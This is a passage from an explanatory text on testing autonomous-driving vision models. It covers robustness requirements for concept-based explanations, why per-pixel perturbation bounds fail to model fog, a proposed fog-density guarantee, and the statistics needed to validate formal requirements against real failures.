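Another kind of requirement limits how much concepts may change when the image changes. *DRIVE* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied a driving model that compares road images with written descriptions of scenes and bases its output on the similarities. It found that small changes to the input could alter both the model's explanations and its driving output. It calls a model dependable only if both stay nearly constant under every input change up to a set size.

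A limit on how much each pixel may change doesn't suit fog. In an earlier example, fog changed the brightness of a distant building by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every brightness on that scale is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a limit that allows every pixel to change by 0.62 also allows a uniform grey image, in which no feature could detect a pedestrian.

A better requirement would be that, for a pedestrian 30 m away, the feature stays above its threshold at every fog density β from 0 to 0.03 per metre. Suppose engineers could prove that the activation changes by at most 0.2 per 0.001 change in β. They could then test 31 evenly spaced densities, and if the activation was more than 0.1 above the threshold at each, it would stay above the threshold at every density in between. The guarantee would cover only one scene, one feature and simulated fog.

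### What would decide between these views

The most direct way to check whether feature tests help would be to give two teams the same driving model and the same number of test scenes. Both teams would see the model's outputs, but only one would also see its activations. Each would predict the conditions in which the car was most likely to fail, and real drives in fog and darkness, on a closed track where necessary, would show which predictions were better. If the team with activations predicted better, manufacturers would have a good reason to use feature tests to choose other tests and find the causes of failures; otherwise, the cost of feature tests would be hard to justify.

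Formal requirements would have to do much more to replace behavioural evidence. Suppose a system fails in 0.3% of scenes, and the car can respond safely whenever it detects a violated requirement. Reducing the remaining failures to one in 160,000 scenes would mean that no more than about one failure in 480 could go undetected. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take about 1,440 independent failures, with a violation detected in every one. Engineers could produce that many failures in simulation, but they would need enough real ones to check that failures caused by real fog or darkness also violate the requirements.
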